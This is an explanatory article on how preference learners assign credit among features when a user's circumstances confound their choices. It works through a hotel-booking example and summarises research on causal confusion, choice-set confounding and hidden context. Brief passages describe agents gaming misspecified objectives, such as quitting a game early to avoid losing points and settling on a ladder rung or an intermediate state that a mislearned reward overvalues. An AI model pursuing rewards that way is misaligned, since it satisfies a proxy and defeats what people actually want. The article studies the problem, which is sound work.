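# Credit assignment when learning user preferences from confounded behaviour

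## Inferring a preference from behaviour

Preference learning is the branch of machine learning that estimates what a person wants from what the person does, such as buying a product, pushing a robot's arm, or clicking on the better of two chatbot answers. Engineers turned to it largely because it is hard to specify by hand what a machine should aim at. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) describes machines that met hand-written objectives literally but not as intended, for instance by leaving a game early to avoid losing points.

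One difficulty in inferring preferences from behaviour is that people choose whole options, not separate properties. Someone who books a hotel gets its location, price, breakfast and gym together, and the record shows only which hotel they chose. To predict their next booking, a program has to decide how much of the choice to attribute to each property. This is the problem of *credit assignment*. It is especially hard when the person's circumstances repeatedly make several properties occur together, because a property that played no part in the choice then predicts it as well as the one that did.

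### Ana's hotels

Suppose a software assistant books Ana's hotels and has records of 20 of her work trips. On every trip, she had an early flight and chose between an airport hotel with a gym and a central hotel without one. She took the airport hotel 18 times. Now she is planning a holiday with no early flight, and the assistant has to book a room.

Each hotel is an option, and a *feature* is a measurable property of an option, such as its distance from the airport or whether it has a gym. The early flight is a *circumstance*, a fact about Ana's situation rather than a preference. Each record of her choosing one of two options over the other is a *preference pair*.

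A *preference* is what Ana would choose, and in which circumstances, if the options were open to her. This includes choices she never faced, such as hotels nobody offered her and trips she never made. In *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025) describe this in terms of causal inference, the part of statistics that deals with cause and effect. They suppose that each person has a hypothetical answer for every pair of options that could have come up. The data contain the answer only for the pair that did come up, and the learner must infer the rest.

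### The logistic choice rule

The usual way to make that inference has two parts. First, the learner gives every option a score, which is a weighted sum of its features. If $f_1, f_2, \dots$ are the features of option $x$ and $w_1, w_2, \dots$ the weights, then

$$s(x) = w_1 f_1(x) + w_2 f_2(x) + \dots$$

A large positive weight means that the person is drawn to the feature, a negative weight that the person avoids it, and a weight of zero that the feature makes no difference. Second, a rule turns scores into probabilities of choice:

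$$P(x \text{ chosen over } y) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s(x) - s(y))}}$$

This is the logistic rule, also known as the Bradley–Terry model after the two statisticians who published it in 1952. A person is more likely to choose the option with the higher score, but never certain to. *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences* (Biyik, Anari and Sadigh, 2024) uses this pair of equations to learn how people want a robot to move, by asking which of two movements they prefer.

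Suppose Ana cares only about gyms, with a weight of 2.2, and the gym feature is 1 for a hotel that has a gym and 0 for one that doesn't. The airport hotel has a gym and the central hotel doesn't, so they score 2.2 and 0, a difference of 2.2. Since $e^{-2.2}$ is about 0.11, the probability that she chooses the airport hotel is 1/1.11, or about 0.9. The probability would be 0.5 with a weight of 0, 0.73 with a weight of 1, and nearly 0.99 with a weight of 4.4. The weight therefore represents both the direction of her preference and how consistently she acts on it.

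To infer the weights, the learner finds those that make the recorded choices most probable under the rule, a method called maximum likelihood. Biyik and colleagues prefer a Bayesian version, which keeps a probability distribution over possible weights and updates it after every answer. Where the features are too many or too vague to list, as with the qualities of a paragraph of prose, engineers replace the weighted sum with a neural network that takes the option as input and outputs a score. In either case the result is a *reward model*, a learned function that scores options by how much the user is predicted to want them. Kaufmann and colleagues call the Bradley–Terry model the prevalent way of learning such scores from comparisons. According to *Lecture 8* of Lambert's course on training language models with human feedback, almost everyone in that field trains on pairs of a chosen and a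 rejected answer.

The logistic rule is a convenience, and economists and psychologists have long doubted its assumptions. Lambert lists the conditions under which a single score can represent a person's preferences, including that the preferences are complete and contain no cycles, and says that essentially none of these conditions is met in practice. He also cites the economist Amartya Sen's argument that a choice and a preference are different things. One of these objections, that people's preferences depend on context, applies directly to Ana. The logistic rule can accommodate this if someone builds the context into the score.

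Giving the early flight its own weight would not change any prediction, because the rule uses only the difference between two scores. The flight is the same whichever hotel Ana picks, so the weight would add the same amount to both scores and cancel out. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar make this observation about prompts, the requests that users type to a language model. The type of task can affect which answer a user prefers only if it changes the value of some property of the answer. For example, a reader may want more brevity in a summary than in a short story. Likewise, the early flight has to change how much Ana values being near the airport. This requires a term in the formula that multiplies nearness to the airport by a number that is 1 before an early flight and 0 otherwise.

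### Three explanations of one record

With that device in hand, three explanations of Ana's bookings can be stated exactly.

- **G**: she likes gyms. The gym has a weight of 2.2 and nothing else counts.
- **A**: she likes being near airports. Nearness to the airport has a weight of 2.2 and nothing else counts.
- **E**: she wants the airport only before an early flight. The product of nearness and early flight has a weight of 2.2 and nothing else counts.

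On a work trip, Ana has an early flight, and the airport hotel has the gym and is near the airport. The hotel therefore scores 2.2 against 0 under each of the three explanations, and the rule gives a probability of 0.9 that she will take it. She took it on 18 of 20 trips, which is the same proportion, so a learner that fitted any one of the three weights alone would settle on about 2.2. A mixture, such as a weight of 1.1 on the gym and 1.1 on nearness, can give the same score, but the three pure cases are enough to show the problem.

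### Correlation, cause and confounder

G, A and E describe the same correlations in Ana's past but give different causes for them. Two variables *correlate* when the value of one helps to predict the value of the other. Causation requires more. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* surveys the view, popular among statisticians, that if X *causes* Y, then changing X in the right way would change Y. In its stock example, a falling barometer needle predicts a storm because low air pressure both moves the needle and brings the storm, but nobody can start a storm by pushing the needle down. The needle's position is therefore evidence about the weather only when nobody has set it.

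In that definition, "in the right way" means that the change must affect Y only through X. Suppose the central hotel built a gym and doubled its prices to pay for it. If Ana then stayed away, we would learn little about her taste for gyms, because the price changed too. A clean test would add a gym to the central hotel and change nothing else. G implies that Ana would then become much more willing to stay there, whereas A and E imply that she would choose as before.

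A *causal feature* is one whose change, with all else held fixed, would change the user's choice. A *spurious feature* predicts the user's choices in the data but does not cause them. If explanation A is true, the gym is spurious, because nearly every hotel Ana picked has one but she may never have used it. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He et al., 2022) makes the same distinction and notes that a spurious feature can correlate with a causal one either because they share a cause or because of how the data was collected. It adds that a variable may be causal in one context but not in another. This is the case under explanation E, where Ana cares about being near the airport only on some nights, so the question of whether she cares about it has no single answer.

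A shared cause of the first kind is a *confounder*, a variable that influences both a feature and the behaviour, and so makes them correlate without one causing the other. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar give the example of a chatbot whose users include doctors. Doctors ask about specialised topics, which lead to answers full of medical jargon, and because of their training they also tend to like detailed answers of that kind. The user's profession is the confounder, and a learner without data on it may conclude from the correlation between jargon and approval that people in general like jargon. In Ana's case, a possible confounder is the early flight, which may put an airport hotel on her shortlist and may also be the reason she chooses it.

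Statisticians have found "confounder" hard to define. Traditionally it meant any variable, fixed before the supposed cause, that was associated with both the cause and the outcome. VanderWeele and Shpitser (2013), in *On the definition of a confounder*, explain that adjusting for some variables that fit this description introduces bias. They call a set of variables sufficient if, once the analyst holds all of them constant, the remaining association between cause and outcome is the real effect. They then define a confounder as a member of a sufficient set that contains no smaller sufficient set. This matters for preference learning because sufficiency is a claim about causes, and VanderWeele and Shpitser note that it usually can't be tested without experiments or strong assumptions. A program therefore can't find the confounders merely by searching its records for correlations.

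Some writers use "confounder" only for variables that the learner cannot see. Swamy (2022), in *Causal confounds in sequential decision making*, uses it this way and describes a program that learns to fly a small drone by imitating a human pilot. A steady wind pushes the pilot off course. The program has no record of the wind, so it treats the swerves as part of the pilot's technique and reproduces them. Here the word covers both visible and hidden variables, but the difference matters in practice. If the assistant's records left out departure times, it could not formulate explanation E and would have to divide all the credit between the gym and the airport.

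### Credit among features and credit over time

"Credit assignment" has an older and more common use in reinforcement learning, where a program learns from rewards through trial and error. A program that wins a long game has made hundreds of moves but receives only one reward, at the end, so it has to work out which moves deserve the credit. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) traces this problem to a 1961 paper by Marvin Minsky and defines the task as learning how much an action influenced a later outcome. The survey distinguishes this temporal problem from the structural one of dividing credit among a neural network's parameters.

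Ana's assistant faces neither of these. It would face the temporal problem if she gave a week's trip one star out of five and it had to work out whether the flight, the hotel or the restaurant had spoiled the week. But each of her 20 records holds a single decision and its immediate result, and the assistant can't tell which property of the hotel influenced her choice. In a game, the order of events at least rules out any move made after the win, but it doesn't help here because the gym and the location come with the same hotel. The assistant also can't replay an old trip with different hotels, as a game-playing program can replay a position with a different move.

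### Booking the holiday

As long as Ana keeps taking the same kind of work trip, an assistant that has settled on the wrong explanation will still make good bookings, because all three explanations favour the airport hotel. They no longer agree when she goes on holiday. The table gives the probability, under each explanation, that Ana would choose the airport hotel.

| Trip and hotels on offer | G: likes gyms | A: likes airports | E: airport only before an early flight |
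|---|---|---|---|
| Work trip, early flight; airport hotel with gym, central hotel without | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Holiday, no early flight; the same two hotels | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Holiday, no early flight; airport hotel without gym, central hotel with one | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.5 |

An assistant that has learned G or A books the airport hotel when offered the usual two. If the gym moves to the central hotel, an assistant that has learned G books the central hotel, while one that has learned A still books the airport hotel. Under E, neither the gym nor the airport matters on this trip, so the figure of 0.5 means that the assistant should choose on other grounds, such as price or the walk to the old town, or ask Ana. If E is true but the assistant has learned A, it books Ana an airport hotel for her holiday because she used to have early flights.

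The holiday is an instance of *distribution shift*, a difference between the situations a learner is trained on and those it is used in. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar measured how much such a shift can harm a reward model for text. They used chatbot answers rated for truthfulness and for following instructions, and simulated a user who gave truthfulness a weight of one quarter and following instructions three quarters. The model saw the answers and the simulated choices, but not the ratings. When the two qualities had a correlation of 0.9 in the training data, the model predicted 67.6 per cent of new choices correctly if the correlation held, and 57.8 per cent if it was made negative. Guessing would have scored 50. Part of that drop had another cause, because a model trained on uncorrelated qualities also fell from 69.3 to 64.5 per cent on the same kind of test. But the loss was roughly twice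 as large with correlated training data, about ten points instead of five, and it would have been hard to predict from scores on familiar data, where the two models differed by less than two points.

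## How circumstances produce a misleading correlation

Ana's circumstances could have produced her 18 airport bookings in several ways, and an assistant that ignores those circumstances makes a different mistake in each case. A *causal graph*, a diagram with a point for each variable and an arrow from each cause to its effect, helps distinguish the cases. Every graph below has an arrow from Ana's tastes to her choice, but the graphs differ in where the arrows from her circumstances lead. The learner is naive, meaning that it fits the logistic rule using only the features of the hotels on record.

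### Limited options

In the simplest graph, one arrow runs from the circumstance to the set of available options, and another runs from that set to the choice. Suppose Ana's work trips coincide with trade fairs, which fill the central hotel. The assistant's records list the central hotel and an airport hotel as options for every trip, but the central hotel was full on 16 of the 20 trips. Ana is indifferent between the two and picked each hotel twice on the other four trips, so she booked the airport hotel 18 times in total. The naive learner treats all 20 bookings as free choices and estimates the airport hotel's advantage at 2.2, when the correct value is zero. For a holiday with rooms at both hotels, it predicts that she will choose the airport hotel with a probability of 0.9 instead of 0.5.

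The total could even be the same if Ana preferred the central hotel to the one at the airport. The central hotel might have been full on 18 trips, and she might have chosen it both times it had a room.

*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) studies what happens when a robot is wrong about the options a person had. In one example, a shop stocks two packs of peanuts, and the shopper notices only the expensive one because of its flashy packaging. The cheaper pack is on the shelf, but it is effectively not an option for her because she hasn't seen it. A robot that assumes she compared both packs will infer that she likes flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts.

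They then simulated people who showed a robot a route across a grid containing lava, and measured how much the robot's later performance suffered from its wrong assumption. The median loss was zero, so many of these mistakes did no harm. Losses were largest when the robot wrongly assumed that the person had the best option of all and also overlooked options that the person did have. These losses were up to ten times as large as the maximum when the robot made only one of these two mistakes. In the extreme case, the person's choice looked to the robot like the worst one available, and the robot learned the reverse of what the person wanted.

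Recommendation programs can also limit the options people see. Xu, Xu and Yang (2023), in *Separating and Learning Latent Confounders to Enhancing User Preferences Modeling*, point out that most feedback concerns items selected by an earlier version of the program. If a promotion puts one kind of item in front of more people, its sales rise, and the next version infers from those sales that more people like it. Similarly, if Ana's assistant began offering her only airport hotels, her later bookings would seem to confirm its first guess. Statisticians can adjust for this *choice-set confounding*, but they need to know what determined the options.

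### Bundled features

Circumstances can also mislead when Ana chooses freely. In this graph, arrows run from the circumstance to two features of the options, but only one of those features has an arrow to the choice. An early flight leads Ana to search near the airport, where hotels cater to business travellers and usually have gyms. If she cares only about location, as in explanation A, nearly every hotel she picks still has a gym. How a learner divides the credit between location and gym depends on its algorithm. If it gives the gym all the credit and only the central hotel has a gym, it will predict that she chooses the airport hotel with probability 0.1, when the true probability is 0.9.

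More records of the same kind don't help, because the learner needs pairs in which the two features conflict. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar give examples from chatbots. Questions about work tend to get formal answers, so there is little data on informal answers to such questions. Complete answers tend to be long, so few are both complete and concise. They also derive how often conflicts occur. If two qualities follow normal distributions with a correlation of $r$, then the proportion of pairs in which one answer is better on the first quality and the other answer is better on the second is

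$$\frac{1}{2} - \frac{\arcsin r}{\pi}$$

When the two qualities are uncorrelated, they conflict in half of all pairs. In UltraFeedback, the collection of rated chatbot answers that they used, truthfulness and following instructions have a correlation of 0.63, so by the formula they conflict in 28 per cent of pairs. A correlation of 0.9 reduces this to 14 per cent, and a perfect correlation reduces it to zero. In pairs without a conflict, one answer is better on both qualities, so it wins however the user weighs them. Ana never had to choose between gym and location on any of her 20 work trips.

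### A changed purpose

Under explanation E, Ana chose freely and the learner may have picked the right feature, but the circumstance changes how much that feature matters. In a graph, nearness and the early flight both have arrows to the choice. Ana wants to be near the airport to catch her plane. A learner that leaves out the flight concludes that she likes airports, and it predicts 0.9 for a holiday when the right figure is 0.5.

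*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) describes Alice, who chooses vegetables over ice cream. She may enjoy vegetables, or she may dislike them and eat them for her health. If she enjoys them, an assistant should cook them more often, but if she eats them only for her health, it should look for a healthier ice cream. Ana's choice is ambiguous in the same way. If she only wants to catch her flight, a central hotel with a taxi booked for five in the morning might suit her just as well.

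The usual way of learning rewards from comparisons does not separate these readings, and Marklund and colleagues show why. In their model, a person comparing two courses of events judges each by the reward along the way plus the reward they expect to follow from where it ends. The standard learner assumes that people count only the reward along the way. When each comparison covers a single step, the learned score therefore includes all of the expected future reward, even with unlimited data. As a result, the learner treats any situation that tends to lead to something good as good in itself.

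In Marklund and colleagues' simplest example, an agent must wait at a starting point, pass through an intermediate stage where it loses 1, and collect a large reward at a goal before returning to the start. Suppose the reward is 100 and the agent has a one in 100 chance of leaving the start at each step. Repeating the route then earns just under 1 per step on average. If the learned reward wrongly gives the intermediate stage a value of 5, the agent can collect 5 per step by staying there, against about 1 for completing the route, but by the person's real standard it loses 1 at every step. They prove that even a slight confusion of means and ends has this result if the goal is valuable enough and hard enough to revisit. They link it to an earlier experiment with the video game Montezuma's Revenge, in which a program climbed a ladder that leads towards a key and stayed on the top rung. The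 proof covers only the simple example, and they expect their exact definition of the confusion to be too strict for most real settings.

Travel companies often see customers change their purpose from one trip to the next. *The Continuous Cold Start Problem in e-Commerce Recommender Systems* (Bernardi, Kamps and colleagues, 2015) shows the activity of a Booking.com customer who made one leisure booking and one business booking, with little activity in between. A customer's past behaviour is a poor guide to the next trip if the purpose has changed.

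If the records don't include the purpose of each trip, the learner averages across purposes. Suppose Ana's history also included 20 holidays, and she took the airport hotel on ten of them. She would then have taken it on 28 of 40 trips. A learner that can't tell work from holidays would settle on a weight of about 0.85 and predict 0.7 for every trip, which is too low for work and too high for holidays. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) call such missing information *hidden context*. Their examples include preferences that depend on the day of the week when the records omit the date. They prove that a standard learner ranks options by the average probability that each is preferred to the others, with the hidden contexts mixed together. As a partial remedy, they propose learning a range of possible scores for each option instead of a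 single number, because a wide range can indicate that something relevant is missing.

### Wrong feature or wrong scope

If E is true, an assistant that learns A makes an error of scope, because it extends Ana's real preference for hotels near the airport from work trips to holidays. It has not learned a spurious feature in the strict sense. Nearness is a causal feature on a work trip, since moving the central hotel next to the terminal, with all else held fixed, would change her choice. Crediting the gym would be an error of feature, because the gym makes no difference on any trip if A or E is true.

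Medical statisticians make a similar distinction between confounding and effect modification. Hammad, Davis and Afsar (2024), in *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, explain that a confounder can make a harmless drug look dangerous, for instance when doctors give it mainly to patients who were already at risk. Analysts should adjust for the confounder to remove its influence. *Effect modification* means that a drug's effect differs between groups, and analysts should report the effect in each group because doctors and patients can use that information. The European Food Safety Authority's *Scientific Committee guidance on appraising and integrating evidence from epidemiological studies* calls effect modification "entirely different from confounding". Its example is an exposure that triples the rate of an illness in men but raises it by 50% in women.

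Ana's assistant likewise needs a different repair for each error. If it has wrongly credited the gym, it should move that weight to location on all trips. This requires evidence from a choice that separates the two features, such as another work trip where the central hotel has the gym. If it has applied her preference for nearness too broadly, it should keep the weight on nearness but limit it to early flights. It would then need evidence from a trip without an early flight, which could involve the usual two hotels.

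Choosing the wrong repair creates new mistakes. Suppose E is true, and Ana complains about an airport hotel on holiday. If the assistant then deletes the weight on nearness, its prediction for her next work trip falls from 0.9 to 0.5, and it may book a hotel that makes her miss her flight. Suppose instead that A is true, and an assistant that has credited her choices to the gym decides she wants one only before early flights. On a work trip where the central hotel has the gym, it will predict 0.1 for the airport hotel, although the correct figure is 0.9.

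Repairs of scope are common in recommendation systems. Bernardi and colleagues see promise in basing each suggestion on the customer's current context, such as location, time, weather and device, and on what other people did in similar contexts. *Beyond Movie Recommendations* (2016) applies the idea to Booking.com's Destination Finder by building profiles of users in context. But Bernardi and colleagues warn that these systems work poorly in contexts they have no data on, and the assistant is in such a context when Ana first goes on holiday.

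### A common cause of requests and judgements

A circumstance can also affect both what a user asks for and how the user judges the result. Suppose when Ana's schedule is full, she asks for an airport hotel and rates it on how quickly she could check in. When she has time to spare, she asks for a central hotel and rates it on the breakfast. The assistant sees her requests and ratings but not her schedule, so it learns that check-in matters at airport hotels and breakfast matters at central ones. One day she has back-to-back meetings in the centre and asks for a hotel there. The assistant books the one with the best breakfast, even though it has a long queue at reception and Ana needs to check in quickly.

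Her schedule changes her standards here, as the flight did under explanation E. But it also changes her requests, so the records contain few cases that would reveal the mistake, such as a busy day with a central hotel. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar tested how much this harms reward models for chatbots. They used HH-RLHF, a collection of conversations published by Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude. The contributors' objectives affected both the prompts and the judgements. Some contributors asked for assistance and chose the more helpful of two answers. Others wrote prompts designed to draw out harmful behaviour, and in that half of the data the less harmful answer counts as the preferred one.

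An extended version of the data by Siththaranjan and colleagues made the test possible. They had added artificial judgements, so that each pair of answers had a verdict on helpfulness and one on harmlessness. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar could then vary how closely prompts and objectives went together. They write $C$ for the objective behind a judgement and $\text{type}(X)$ for the half of the data that the prompt $X$ came from, and define

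$$\rho = P(\text{type}(X) = C)$$

The experiment used six training sets of 30,000 comparisons each, with both objectives equally common. Across the sets, ρ, the share of prompts judged by the objective that inspired them, rose from 0.5 to 1.0. At ρ = 0.5, the type of prompt carries no information about the objective. At ρ = 1.0, every prompt is judged by the objective that inspired it, as in the data Anthropic collected. The models received the objective as an input but not the type of prompt.

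They compared three models, which all take the text as a list of numbers produced by the language model Llama-3-8B. In the *Base* model, one neural network takes the text and the objective together and outputs a score. The *Multihead* model first converts the text into a set of learned features without using the objective, then passes them to one of two smaller networks, depending on the objective. The *Adversarial* model adds another network that is trained to predict the objective from those features, while the rest of the model is trained to make that prediction fail. The reasoning is that features that reveal the objective probably do so through the type of prompt, which should not decide which answer is better.

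The table gives the percentage of new comparisons that each model predicted correctly. A comparison is matched if the type of prompt fits the objective, and mismatched otherwise.

| ρ | Base, mismatched | Multihead, mismatched | Adversarial, mismatched | Base, matched | Multihead, matched | Adversarial, matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 60.0 | 62.9 | 63.7 | 60.9 | 66.0 | 66.3 |
| 0.6 | 59.6 | 62.4 | 63.0 | 61.3 | 67.0 | 67.3 |
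| 0.7 | 58.4 | 60.6 | 62.3 | 62.5 | 67.2 | 67.6 |
| 0.8 | 56.7 | 58.6 | 61.3 | 63.7 | 67.6 | 67.9 |
| 0.9 | 55.9 | 56.3 | 58.9 | 64.2 | 67.9 | 68.4 |
| 1.0 | 54.9 | 53.8 | 53.5 | 64.1 | 67.9 | 68.4 |

As ρ rises, every model gets worse on mismatched comparisons and better on matched ones. A developer who tested only on data like the training data would therefore see improvement even as the model got worse on other data. At ρ = 1.0, the Adversarial model scores 68.4 per cent on matched comparisons and 53.5 per cent on mismatched ones, which is little better than guessing.

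The design inspired by causal reasoning helped when some mismatched examples remained in training. On mismatched comparisons, the Adversarial model beat the Base model by 3.7 points at ρ = 0.5 and by 4.6 points at ρ = 0.8. Most of the gain at 0.5 came from using separate networks for the two objectives, whereas nearly all the gain at 0.9 came from the adversarial training. At ρ = 1.0, the Adversarial model did 1.4 points worse than Base. No training example then showed how someone concerned with helpfulness would judge the answers to a harmful prompt, and a different architecture could not supply that information.

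Kobalczyk and van der Schaar set out assumptions under which a model could generalise reliably. *Consistency* means that the recorded choice is the one the person would make whenever they faced that prompt and those answers. *Unconfoundedness* means that no unobserved variable influences both the texts a person sees and their preferences. *Positivity* means that every combination of prompt and answers has some chance of appearing. This is unrealistic for language because there are too many possible texts, so they replace positivity with two assumptions about features. *Latent sufficiency* means that a set of underlying features captures everything in the text that affects the person's preference, and *latent positivity* means that every combination of those features has some chance of appearing. If the user's objective is a confounder, the learner must account for it, and every combination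 of features must be possible under each objective. The data at ρ = 1.0 probably fails this last condition, and so do Ana's records, which contain no slow trips to airport hotels.

These assumptions are sufficient but not strictly necessary. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar note that data from several different environments may let a learner rely on weaker assumptions. Their experiment was easier than real life in that the models knew each user's objective. Ana's assistant would have to infer her schedule or ask about it.

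Weather is a simpler common cause. *Offline Context Affects Online Reviews* (2022) combined 12 years of hotel bookings and reviews with weather records. On rainy days people wrote 6.5 per cent more reviews and gave ratings 0.1 points lower, probably because rain lowers their mood and leaves them more time to write. This drop is small, but it equals 59 per cent of the average difference between four-star and five-star hotels in the data. A learner without weather data would attribute the lower ratings to the hotels.

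Some recommendation systems try to infer such influences when nobody has recorded them. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Structure Representation Learning of Unobserved Confounders in Latent Space for Recommendation*, give the example of a listener who plays quiet music in the library and other music elsewhere. Their model learns one set of hidden variables for the user's tastes and another for outside influences, such as weather and location, which can affect each user differently. They report average improvements of up to 9.55 per cent over earlier methods. To separate the two sets, however, they assume that the outside influences are independent of the user, which they acknowledge excludes anything closely tied to the person, such as background or social relationships. Ana's early flights come with her job, so they would not easily fit that assumption.

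## What a record of choices can and cannot settle

Ana's assistant has 20 bookings and three explanations for them: she likes gyms (G), she likes being near airports (A), or she wants to be near the airport only before an early flight (E). Bayes' rule determines how much the bookings should change the probability of each explanation. The assistant starts with a *prior*, the probability it gives each explanation before using the bookings. It multiplies each prior by the *likelihood*, the probability of the bookings if that explanation were true. It then rescales the results to add up to one, which gives the *posteriors*.

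### Ana's trips under Bayes' rule

All three explanations give a probability of 0.9 that Ana takes the airport hotel on a work trip and 0.1 that she takes the central one. Her 18 airport bookings and two central ones, in the order she made them, therefore have the same likelihood under each explanation:

$$0.9^{18} \times 0.1^{2} \approx 0.0015$$

If the assistant starts with a prior of 1/3 for each explanation, the posterior for G is

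$$P(G \mid \text{20 trips}) = \frac{\frac{1}{3} \times 0.0015}{\frac{1}{3} \times 0.0015 + \frac{1}{3} \times 0.0015 + \frac{1}{3} \times 0.0015} = \frac{1}{3}$$

The sum is the same for A and E. After 2,000 such trips the likelihood would be much smaller, but it would still be equal under all three explanations, so it would cancel and leave each with a probability of 1/3.

The bookings do almost rule out a fourth explanation, that Ana picks hotels at random. Random choice gives her 20 choices a likelihood of $0.5^{20}$, or about one in a million, and each of the other three explanations makes them roughly 1,600 times more probable. If all four explanations are equally probable at the start, random choice has a posterior probability of about 0.02 per cent after the bookings. The assistant can then be almost certain that something draws Ana to the airport hotel, but it still can't tell which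 of the other three explanations is correct.

The 20 trips leave unequal priors unchanged, just as they do equal ones. Suppose the assistant has seen many other business travellers, and so gives E a prior of 0.6, A 0.3 and G 0.1. Its posteriors after the trips are the same. These figures may be sensible, but they are based on other people, and no number of work trips would correct them if Ana were unusual.

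An explanation is *identifiable* if enough data of the given kind would single it out from its rivals. *Consider or Choose?* (2023), which studies how shoppers narrow down their options, calls a model identifiable if the probabilities of the observed choices determine it uniquely. In its example of an unidentifiable model, every customer ranks all the products and buys the highest-ranked one on offer. Different mixtures of rankings can produce the same sales. In general, if several explanations agree about every situation in the data, only a prior or a new kind of situation can separate them.

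A holiday is a new kind of situation. If Ana is offered the usual two hotels and books the central one, the likelihood is 0.1 under G, 0.1 under A and 0.5 under E. The posteriors then move from 1/3 each to 1/7 for G, 1/7 for A and 5/7 for E. G and A remain equally probable because they give this choice the same likelihood too. The assistant can ask Ana a well-chosen question instead of waiting for such a trip.

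It matters whether the informative situations are rare or missing. If the central hotel had the only gym on one work trip in 100, then 2,000 trips would include about 20 that separate G from A, which is plenty. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar make this distinction about their experiment with truthfulness and following instructions. They attribute the loss of accuracy to a shortage of training pairs in which the two qualities conflicted. There were some such pairs, so a learner with unlimited data could have worked out how the user weighs the two qualities.

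### Recording the circumstance

People encounter new kinds of situation in ordinary life, but a learner can use this variation only if its records distinguish the situations. For example, someone might use an app to order coffee rather than tea on 36 of 40 days when travelling, and on 12 of 60 days at home. If the app doesn't record which days were which, it has only a total of 48 coffees in 100 days, and the user looks almost indifferent. Separating the days gives rates of 90 per cent when travelling and 20 per cent at home, so the pooled rate of 48 per cent is a poor prediction for both kinds of day.

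Splitting the records by circumstance and estimating a separate rate for each group is called *stratification*. Under the logistic rule, coffee's advantage over tea is about 2.2 on travel days and −1.4 at home, whereas the pooled records give −0.1. The method assumes that no other circumstance affects the choice within a group. If this user travels only on early trains and drinks coffee because of the hour, the 90 per cent rate would predict their choice well on the next early train but poorly on an afternoon train. Splitting the records further helps only while each group has enough of them, and ten yes-or-no circumstances would create 1,024 possible groups for these 100 days.

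The travel-day figure has another weakness. Suppose that on those days the user buys drinks from a station kiosk that sells no tea, and the app records any order without coffee as tea. If the four "teas" were bottles of water, the 90 per cent is how often the user chose coffee over water. It doesn't measure preference between coffee and tea, so the user may like tea just as much on the road as at home.

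What the travel days lack is *overlap*: positivity, the requirement that every combination has some chance of appearing, must hold within each circumstance. If $z$ is a combination of features and $c$ a circumstance, the condition is

$$0 < P(z \mid c) < 1$$

for every $z$ and $c$ that matter to the comparison. Ana's work trips meet this condition for the two hotels as they stood, if both had rooms, but not for gym against location or for nights without an early flight.

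Analysts often can't check for overlap because nobody recorded the options. *Risk Preference Types, Limited Consideration, and Welfare* (2023) notes that researchers generally don't know which alternatives were available to a person, for instance because they can't see the person's budget.

### Options that depend on the person

The kiosk's stock did not depend on the user's tastes. The problem is harder when a website picks products to suit each customer, because what people see then correlates with what they like. *Choice Set Confounding in Discrete Choice* (Tomlinson, Ugander and Benson, 2021) illustrates this with people choosing a pet. A quarter of them are cat people, who pick a dog one time in four, the rest are dog people, who pick a dog three times in four, and nobody picks a fish. Three quarters of the cat people see only a cat and a dog, while three quarters of the dog people see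 a cat, a dog and a fish. For 1,600 people, this gives the following figures.

| Pets on offer | Cat people | Dog people | Share choosing a dog | Share after reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat, dog | 300 | 300 | 50% | 62.5% |
| Cat, dog, fish | 100 | 900 | 70% | 62.5% |

The fish changed nobody's mind, but the selection that included it was shown to more dog people, so in the raw records adding a fish seems to make dogs more popular. *Inverse probability weighting* corrects for this by weighting each record by one divided by the probability that such a person would see that selection. A cat person had a probability of 3/4 of seeing just the cat and the dog, so each of the 300 who did counts as 4/3 of a person. A dog person had a probability of 1/4, so each of the 300 who did counts as four people. The reweighted group contains 400 cat people and 1,200 dog people, the same proportions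 as the population, and 62.5 per cent of it picks the dog.

Weighting works only if the recorded facts about people account for every link between their tastes and the options they saw. That is plausible when a program selected the options and the analyst has the same data as the program. Tomlinson and colleagues find it less plausible when people browse for themselves. The method also needs overlap, meaning that every kind of person must have some chance of seeing each selection. If no dog people saw a selection, no weight can make them count as 1,200. If a selection is very unlikely for some kind of person, the few such records get very large weights and make the estimate unstable.

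Analysts can instead put facts about the person into the score, as E does with the early flight. If those facts capture every difference in what people want, the learner recovers individual preferences as well as the average. This condition is hard to meet because a customer's taste in hotels can depend on almost anything, even though a booking site may use only a handful of facts about the customer to choose which hotels to show.

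Without facts about the person, neither remedy can be used. Tomlinson and colleagues prove that choice-set confounding can then produce any pattern of choices. They imagine one person for each possible set of options, who sees only that set and has whatever tastes produce the choices recorded from it. Together these people reproduce the pattern, although none of their tastes would change if the options changed. A learner therefore can't tell whether the fish changed people's preferences or was only offered to different people.

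In a survey of San Francisco commuters, 72 per cent of the 1,661 people with a certain set of options drove alone, compared with 83 per cent of the 829 who had the same options and could also cycle. Researchers had often used this survey, and another about trips to the shops, to test models in which options influence one another's appeal. Tomlinson and colleagues found that adding such influences greatly improved the fit of a simple model, but the improvement was no longer statistically significant once the model included the respondents' characteristics (p = 0.08 for commuting and 0.36 for shopping). They think choice-set confounding is the more likely explanation, because earlier analysts had used those same characteristics to work out each person's options. Driving, for example, counted as an option only for people with a licence and a car in the household. The commuting result does not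 rule out a small influence between options.

Hotel searches on Expedia gave a less clear result. The apparent influences remained after the model included facts such as the size of the customer's party, but those facts are far from a full description of a customer's tastes. Reweighting by the same facts made a high price count much less against a hotel. This is probably because Expedia had already picked out hotels in the right area and of the right standard, so customers chose among them on price, and an ordinary model overestimated how much they cared about it. The correction can't be tested directly on these searches because no one knows what the customers would have booked from a random list. In simulated data, where a direct test was possible, a stronger link between tastes and options made ordinary models more accurate on data with the same link and less accurate on randomly drawn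 options. Reweighting made the simpler models more accurate on the random options.

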